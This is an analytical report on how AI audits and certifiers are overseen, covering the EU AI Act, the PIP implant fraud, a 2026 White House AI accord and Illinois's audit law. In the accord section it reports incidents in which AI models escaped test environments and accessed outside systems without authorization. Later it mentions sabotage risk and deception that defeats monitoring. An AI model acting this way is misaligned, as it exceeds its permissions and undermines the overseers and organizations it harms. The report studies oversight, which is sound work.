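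Europe's national accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and they also have better incentives than the US accounting firms that once reviewed each other. They are non-profit public authorities, and EU law forbids them to compete with each other. But expelling a member would cast doubt on every certifier it had accredited, so the others have good reason to ask for corrections instead.

Accreditors who evaluate one another can't establish that the standard they all apply is the right one. If the standard requires certifiers to examine paperwork when they should be testing products, every accreditor will apply it faithfully and every peer will approve. Peers also see very few of the certifiers' audits. If an accreditor watches 2% of a certifier's audits, and visiting peers accompany it on 2% of those occasions, the peers see one audit in 2,500, and they are there to judge the accreditor.

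### Which AI systems need a notified body

Far fewer systems need an outside assessment than the phrase "high-risk" suggests.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration or justice | The provider |
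| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The biometric systems are those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. The "official standards" are harmonized standards, which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself. Until either exists, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

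Hiring software is in the third row. An employer in New York must have an outside auditor test such a tool for bias, though the audit may be poor. In the EU, the provider assesses its own tool, but against a much longer list of requirements. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the uses in that row without a new law. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

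For AI in regulated products, the Act uses the classifications and procedures of older product laws. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices, including some in high-risk classes, are exempt from third-party assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to their AI.

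They also found that some of the older procedures have the certifier examine only the product, and others only the manufacturer's management. Under the original AI Act, an assessor could approve AI in a product without looking at how the provider would handle changes in the AI's behavior. They warned that the Commission's first proposal for amending the Act would have created the opposite problem by letting some assessors examine the organization without testing the AI. The final amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require assessors to examine both the AI and the organization behind it, and to keep monitoring the provider's quality management.

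The amendments also set special rules for some systems built on a company's own general-purpose AI model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider pays that body directly but doesn't appoint it, much as in the scheme Gujarat adopted. The Commission can end its arrangement with the body at once if the work is poor. The Commission would also have to investigate the body's competence, even though the body acts on its behalf.

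### Later deadlines and the first certifiers

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

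The delay came partly because the accreditation chain wasn't ready. In its proposal, the Commission cited delays in designating national authorities and certifiers. Notified bodies that already work under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may for now assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect.

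In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first accredited certifier of biometric AI under the Act. Its press release describes the company as authorized to do conformity assessments, but an accredited certifier can't act as a notified body until a member state has notified it and the period for objections has passed. Counting accreditation announcements can therefore overstate the number of notified bodies. The Commission has to publish the official list and keep it up to date.

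DEKRA also urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, which has since been postponed by 16 months. Certifiers that invested early must now wait longer for the law to require manufacturers to get certified.

### What a notified body may and may not do

The Act's independence rules are stricter than New York's. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do consulting work that conflicts with their independence. The body must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

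Providers are still the customers of the notified bodies that certify them. A provider can normally go to any notified body in the EU, so it can look for a fast or lenient one. The Act's main defense is to require notified bodies to tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so if a provider fails in one country and tries another, the second notified body should know about the failure.

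A notified body may subcontract part of an assessment if the provider agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, which remains fully responsible for the work and must have enough in-house expertise to judge it. The notified body must keep the relevant documents available to the notifying authority for five years after the subcontract ends. The Act requires it to publish a list of its subsidiaries but not of its outside subcontractors.

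If a notifying authority has good reason to think that a notified body is failing, it must investigate and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. It then has three months to report on the effects on existing certificates, and must have the body suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued. Other certificates can remain valid under certain conditions. After a withdrawal, for example, they stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects honest providers, but it would also give other notified bodies more work when a large one loses its designation, so an authority might hesitate to withdraw a designation when capacity is short.

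### A challenge that nobody can force

Under Article 37 of the AI Act, the European Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt that a notified body is competent or still meets the requirements. The Commission can demand the notifying authority's information about the body. If it finds a failure, it asks the member state to act, and if the state doesn't, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

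This gives the Commission power over a captured or negligent national authority. But the procedure goes through a committee of member states, so the governments that designate notified bodies have a say in whether the Commission may overrule one of them.

The article is much less useful to an outsider. The Commission must investigate only "where necessary", and a complainant has no right to a decision. Older product laws are firmer. The EU's rules on pleasure boats, *Directive 2013/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), require the Commission to investigate every case in which someone brings a doubt to its attention. *Article 47* of the 2017 medical-device rules does much the same and also lets the Commission start a new assessment of the notified body. The AI Act's wording may spare the Commission from investigating pointless complaints, but it also lets the Commission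 set aside awkward ones.

The Act separately requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, without saying who may use it. A provider refused a certificate will have both a reason to appeal and the documents to support its case. People harmed by an AI system that should not have been certified will usually lack those documents, because assessors are bound by professional secrecy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticizes the Act for giving researchers and civil society no right of access to data or models, unlike the Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to platform data. Without such access, rival notified bodies are the outsiders best placed to notice a careless assessment, but they are automatically told only about refusals and must ask about certificates issued.

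### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was later sentenced to four years in prison.

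The implants carried the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. PIP had chosen and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system and the design of its implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Mas admitted telling his staff to hide the industrial gel from the auditors.

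TÜV Rheinland argued that it was a victim of the fraud and had done what the rules required. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued it for €40,000 in damages. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body's duties were.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that the rules existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a negligent notified body must compensate them.

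The first part of the ruling is a weak way to catch fraud, because a certifier that doesn't look for evidence is unlikely to find any, and so may never come under the duty to look harder. The court's reading of the rules at the time was reasonable, which is more worrying, because an official checking TÜV Rheinland's files against those rules would have been prone to miss fraud for the same reason.

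National courts disagreed about compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it culpably neglects its duties. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland negligent. Such rulings give certifiers a financial reason to be careful without adding another inspector, but they came more than a decade after the implants left the market.

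Testing the gel would have worked much better than reading about it. If only half of the implants had contained the industrial gel, a laboratory testing five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one that did. The samples would have had to come from hospitals or the warehouse, because PIP would have supplied five good ones if asked for samples.

### What the medical-device reform changed, and what it cost

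The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies for medical devices in 2013, and its 2017 Medical Device Regulation went further. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. These visits and tests are close to a backcheck, and they directly address what went wrong at PIP.

The other main change is that national authorities no longer assess applicants for notified body status on their own. A joint assessment team, normally of one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, also visits the applicant and can record its disagreement with the national authority. Similar teams take part in later reassessments. This makes it harder for a country to go easy on a certifier that employs its citizens and attracts business. The outside experts still come from the same community of regulators, but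 they examine the certifier directly, whereas EA's peers examine only its accreditor.

Joint assessments contributed to a severe shortage of certifiers. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices early in the 2010s, but only about 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Some certifiers had also merged or left the market, and Britain had left the EU. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, because it feared that hospitals would run out of them.

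By October 2026 the number of notified bodies had recovered to 51, according to *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a software company. The release cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a product certificate takes more than 13 months. An estimated 15,000 or more applications are waiting, about 300 for each body.

The company says that an assessor needs only six to ten weeks to review a device's technical documentation, and that most of the remaining time is spent asking the manufacturer questions and waiting for answers. It sells software to shorten this process, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But if it is right, much of the delay comes from incomplete files and long queues and does nothing to make patients safer.

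From February 25, 2027, notified bodies will face binding time limits and a cap on how often they can pause the clock to question a manufacturer. From 2028, they must also publish their median times. Patients should get useful devices sooner, but a notified body that has used up its pauses may have to choose between refusing a certificate and granting it with a doubt unresolved. Publishing how many faults unannounced visits uncover would give notified bodies some credit for care as well as speed.

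These figures measure capacity and delay. They don't show whether certificates have become more reliable, which would require testing certified devices from hospitals before and after the reform. The case for unannounced tests is still strong, because they would very probably have caught PIP's fraud. The case for joint assessments is weaker, because the trouble at PIP lay largely in what the rules required of certifiers. Those rules may change again, as the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising the medical-device regulation, and with it the list that links product laws to the AI Act.

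The AI Act adopted only part of the reform. It has no joint assessment teams of its own, so a single national authority can designate the certifier of a face recognition system, subject to objections from the others. Under the Act's third-party procedure, the notified body audits the provider periodically, but the audits don't have to be unannounced, and retesting the AI system during them is optional. A provider could repeat PIP's trick by submitting one version of a model for assessment and selling another. To catch this, a notified body would have to test the version that customers are using, without telling the provider first.

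## The White House Accord and the first state audit law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. It relies on a one-page agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, and on laws in three states. The agreement commits the companies to work with outside auditors, but each company decides whom to hire and what to ask them. One of those states, Illinois, has passed the first US law requiring annual audits of large frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

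### The text of the accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed it on September 29, as did the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

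The accord followed several incidents in which AI models got into other organizations' computers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during internal testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without authorization.

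The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main provisions. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment. (Alignment means that a model behaves as its developer intends.) They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways.
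2. An internal team that makes sure these controls "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words "as intended" are a weak point because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company plans to test a model once, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor who confirms that the test took place can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if a later update makes the model more dangerous. The accord sets no minimum for what the controls must catch, so a company can pass more easily if its plans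 are modest.

Power's complaint about auditors who examine a company's systems of control rather than its work also applies to the third layer. Under the accord, a company could meet the commitment by hiring a firm that only reads records of the monitoring. It could also hire a technical evaluator to attack the model and check whether the monitoring detects the attack, which would be much closer to a backcheck.

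### The deadlines set in December

Reuters, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on the first dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
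| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor, but none of these dates is a deadline for completing an audit.

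The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. An auditor who starts in December could help write the standards in January and then judge the company against them, which the accord does not forbid.

### A chain that ends in the boardroom

The table shows who appoints and pays each layer and who receives its reports. The accord doesn't mention payment, so the third column is based on the assumption that each company pays for its own arrangements.

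| Layer | Appointed by | Paid by | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | The company | The board committee |
| Internal team | The company | The company | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | The company | The company | The board committee |
| Board committee | The company | The company | Nobody named |

The external auditor is a third party, but the company chooses it, and under the accord, the auditor's report goes only to the company's directors. The accord doesn't require the company to publish the report or send it to the government.

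Under the accord, the chain therefore ends at the board committee. Its members might not understand the technology, depend on the chief executive for their seats, or hear only what the internal team wants them to hear. Shareholders normally elect directors, but the accord doesn't give shareholders the reports they would need to notice a failure. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to judge whether the company is keeping the promise he signed.

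US public companies have similar layers of checks on their accounts, but the PCAOB also inspects their auditors. The accord copies the layers inside the company but includes no equivalent of the PCAOB.

It also leaves out enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the document imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly lied about its audits might face action under consumer-protection or securities law, but those laws would do little about a company that hired a lenient auditor and said nothing publicly about its audits.

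The federal government could still become an outside reviewer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement, which Trump ordered in June, for officials to examine frontier models before release. On October 4, he announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Officials who take an interest can press companies for answers, as the December meeting showed. But the accord gives them no right to see an audit report, and a later administration might not question companies.

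### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Earlier that day, he had said the US should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. His administration presents AI as a contest with China, and on that view, a rule that slows American developers has a drawback even if it makes their products safer.

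He also said that the companies would help police one another, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. That would be a ring like Hurwicz's, but the accord only has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If they did review one another, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the accounting firms that passed Arthur Andersen.

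A stronger argument is that the companies building frontier models know things about them that regulators don't. The National Law Review warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. An agreement on controls and independent tests can stay the same while the technology changes, and it can also start sooner. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules partly because its certifiers weren't ready, whereas the accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing.

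NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as companies intend. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to a BBC report cited in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). This is some evidence that a company will hold itself back. But outsiders can't tell from this case how often a company should have stopped a release and didn't, which is what an audit would mainly need to establish.

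### Objections from critics and from auditors

Most critics objected to self-regulation itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that it could produce "only minimal safeguards". Weatherall's objection is the most damaging for the audits, because even an honest, skilled auditor may have nothing to measure a company against except its own plans.

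The cybersecurity expert Michael Adjei offers milder criticism in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*. He welcomes the accord as better than nothing, but notes that the companies will appoint their own auditors and their own boards will review the findings. He thinks this is a lot to ask of organizations whose incentive is to move fast.

Professional technology auditors had a narrower complaint. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favored accredited auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord never defines who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, a firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues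 a favorable report. Readers have reason to doubt the firm's objectivity if it also helped design those controls, and customers may take a limited finding for a general endorsement if the largest risks were outside the scope.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules on auditors. He has the same kind of interest as Desai and is open about it. He thinks a credible market protects the public and also stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Cheap, worthless reports undercut Gujarat's careful pollution auditors this way.

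Anyone can check these two critics' description of the accord against a one-page document, so their commercial interest doesn't weaken it. That interest matters more for the remedy. A rule that only accredited firms may audit would help Schellman, and could shut out small research groups that are better at breaking into a model than at reviewing a company's paperwork. Desai partly concedes this. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, assurance firms know how to test internal controls, and neither background is enough for every part of the job. She recommends accreditation only "where appropriate", alongside disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work.

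Another gap in the accord is auditors' access to records. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors need the underlying records, including what data a company used to train its models, how the models changed over time and what they did after release. The accord promises auditors none of these records, and New York's hiring-software auditors also had trouble with access.

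### What Illinois requires

Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, in May 2026. The vote was 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The audit requirement starts later, on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

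The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Large developers, broadly those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models.

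California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow nearly the same template as the Illinois law, but they rely on disclosure and don't require an annual independent audit. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

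The Illinois law settles several questions about the auditor that the accord leaves open. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the developer must also give the auditor access to relevant materials.

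The developer must publish the report within 30 days and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no penalties | Law, with civil penalties |
| First deadline for audits | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Annual audits from 2028 |
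| Who may audit | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | A competent auditor with no financial stake in the developer |
| Auditor's pay | No rule | May not depend on the results |
| Auditor's access | No rule | Access to relevant materials |
| Who receives the report | A committee of the company's board | The public, the Attorney General and the emergency management agency |

The ban on pay that depends on results rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it does less to address an auditor's fear of losing a client. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another four years if there is no trouble. This year's fee is the same whatever the report says, but a harsh report puts $8 million at risk. The rule implies that the developer still pays the auditor. Very few companies are large enough to need an auditor, so a lost client would be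 hard to replace. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would address this problem better than a rule about how to calculate the fee.

The Act also has a milder version of the "as intended" problem. Latham & Watkins describe the audits as compliance audits, and much of what a developer must comply with is the framework it wrote itself. But Illinois specifies the topics the framework must cover and requires the developer to publish it, so outsiders can read a vague framework and complain about it. The accord lets companies keep their internal standards private.

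### Who reviews the auditor in Illinois

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a *Chicago Tribune* column, Bramwell (2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist. Many accountants can test internal controls and many people can attack software, but far fewer have experience judging whether a frontier developer has its catastrophic risks under control. Because companies are already hiring auditors for the accord, some firms will have had a year of practice by 2028. However, they will have practiced on terms set by their clients, and may bring those habits to audits under the Act.

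The Act requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't appear to make anyone responsible for checking that they are. According to LegiScan's summary, the emergency management agency will run the reporting system, issue guidance and prepare annual reports, in consultation with the Attorney General. The summary mentions no license for auditors, no inspection of their files and no power to bar a bad one. The proposed oversight body for AI auditors would fill this gap.

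The chain of oversight in Illinois therefore ends with two public offices that read the reports. They are an improvement on a board committee because the developer neither appoints nor pays them, and voters elect the Attorney General. But an office can receive a report without checking it well. New York City's agency missed most of the potential violations at the companies it reviewed, and an emergency management agency could easily do as badly if it doesn't hire people who understand frontier models.

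Outsiders have a limited role. They can read the published report, and the Act protects employees who reveal violations in good faith, so those who know the auditor missed something can say so at less risk. But the Act gives nobody a right to sue under it, and it exempts some of the information from the state's public-records law, which will make it harder for researchers to get the evidence behind a conclusion they doubt.

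The state will nevertheless have one good way to test the auditors. Developers must report critical safety incidents as well as audit results, so officials can compare the two. If an auditor finds a company's monitoring sound in March, and in June that monitoring misses a model breaking into an outside system, officials should ask what the auditor tested. One such case could be bad luck, but several involving the same auditor probably wouldn't be. This check would cost little and wouldn't require a new agency. But it would come only after the harm, and would miss any incident that the developer failed to detect or chose not to report.

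## The proposed oversight body for AI auditors

New York City's hiring law, the White House Accord and the Illinois audit law all depend on auditors whose work no one is assigned to inspect. Since 2022, researchers have proposed an oversight body that would set rules for AI auditors, inspect their work and penalize bad audits, much as the PCAOB does for financial auditors. The most detailed plan, from January 2026, is fairly clear about what the body would do but less clear about who would pay the auditors and who would oversee the body.

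### What AI auditors thought of oversight

In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the first broad survey of the people who audit AI. They identified 438 people at 189 organizations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Of the respondents, 56 had worked on an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardized framework and set of tools. Most said they favored publishing results, but of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven provided documentation and four linked to results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented publication. Eighty percent of the auditors had recommended changes that a company never made to its AI system.

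Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but they were much less keen on regulating auditors. Of 13 possible regulations, they ranked accreditation of auditors among the bottom three, along with a central body to oversee AI systems. Auditors' reluctance to be inspected may not fully explain this, since nearly two-thirds of the respondents weren't auditors. One legitimate worry was that accreditation could shut out journalists, researchers and community groups, who have exposed some of the worst AI systems. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended that someone formally evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

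In the same year, Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set standards for audits, discipline auditors who broke them, and decide whether to require auditors to rotate between clients or bar them from selling other services. It might also vet the auditors who get access to confidential systems.

Their evidence came from other industries. Every third-party scheme they surveyed in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor requires auditors to be accredited. That doesn't show accreditation works, and the studies they cite on stricter licensing of accountants and dentists mostly found no improvement in quality. The evidence for training is stronger. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial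 found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

### A PCAOB for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Many of the paper's several dozen authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they might gain from a large audit market. They are also among the few people who have done this kind of work.

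The body would write baseline standards, check whether auditors follow them and publish analysis of the market. It could grant and revoke auditors' credentials, fine them, and refer serious cases for enforcement. A government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy. As a non-profit outside the civil service, the body could pay staff more than a government agency could, which it would need to do to compete with a very rich industry for them.

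Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the body from capture. It would have more than one source of funding, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could endorse its standards and have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it.

Passing the necessary laws will take time, so the paper recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay in the meantime for independent watchdogs to assess audits and publish the results at least quarterly. The watchdogs could start with the auditors that companies are hiring under the accord. They would have no power to demand an audit file, but they could at least say which companies had published a report detailed enough to check.

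### Four levels of assurance

An oversight body can't judge an audit without knowing how thorough it was meant to be. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception.

The levels differ mainly in access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box access is somewhere in between.

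| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, extensive documents and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
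| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading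 companies.

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. In January 2026, the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One problem is that an auditor can examine every model a company discloses and still not know whether there is another one. To rule out undisclosed models, auditors would need a trustworthy account of how the company used its computing power, and even then someone could carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick.

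The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are small sums for a frontier AI company, so money is less of an obstacle than getting access and staff.

AAL-3 also depends on the reforms in the rest of the paper. At that level, the auditee must not pay the auditor, and an oversight body must receive the full report and be able to inspect the audit. No company can get such an audit until somebody else sets up the oversight body and the payment system.

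The levels would make it harder to pass off a light audit as a thorough one. The accord doesn't say how deep an audit must go, so a company could satisfy it with an AAL-1 audit or less. If the report had to state the audit's level, customers would at least know how much of it relied on the company's own claims.

### How the body would judge an audit

Disclosure is the easiest thing to check. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that covers who did an evaluation, what it included, and any limits on access or publication. It also prohibits pay that depends on the results. Anyone can compare a report with these requirements. But a careless auditor can meet all the disclosure requirements, so readers of a compliant report know what kind of audit it was, but not whether it was done well.

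Accreditation would test people before they audit anything. The paper proposes a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, which partly addresses the worry that accreditation would shut out talented outsiders.

Re-performance tests the audit itself by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. It would be considerably better than the PCAOB's file inspections, and closer to the backchecks in Gujarat.

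However, it would be harder to organize than in Gujarat, because a company may have changed its model within days, while a chimney is still there ten days later. The company would have to keep a copy of the exact version that the first auditor tested, with the same settings and safeguards.

AI auditors also do very few audits. Gujarat's auditors made so many visits that a habitual cheat was almost certain to face a backcheck, but a frontier AI auditor might do only three audits a year. If the body repeated one audit in five, that auditor would have about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of getting through the year without a backcheck. Repeating a random part of every audit would be better.

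### Why agreement is not accuracy

Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is a good way to find unreliable auditors, because if two disagree about a factual claim, at least one is wrong, but it is much less useful for finding accurate ones.

Suppose a company makes 100 safety claims, 80 true and 20 false. Two auditors, A and B, rely on documents the company picked. The documents make 14 of the false claims look true, so both auditors accept those claims. Both reject the other six false claims. Each also wrongly rejects four true claims, with none in common.

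Two other auditors, C and D, run their own tests. Each correctly judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the two auditors agree | 92% | 82% |
| Claims each auditor judges correctly | 82% | 90% |
| False claims each auditor accepts | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| True claims each auditor rejects | 4 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

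An oversight body that ranked auditors by agreement would choose A and B, who miss seven times as many false claims as C and D. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't change the ranking. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It is 0.56 for A and B and 0.53 for C and D.

A and B share a blind spot, and re-performance "with the same access" would preserve it, because the second auditor would get the same selected documents. To avoid this, the oversight body could sometimes give the second auditor more access than the first, which would show whether the original access was adequate. Or it could apply Rahman's idea and give auditors a test model with planted flaws, which would directly measure how accurately they detect those flaws.

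### Disputed findings

Companies will sometimes have good reason to object to an audit. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors in a draft, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document the responses and include them in the final record where appropriate. If the two sides still disagreed, the dispute could go to arbitration, possibly by the oversight body. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it was withholding.

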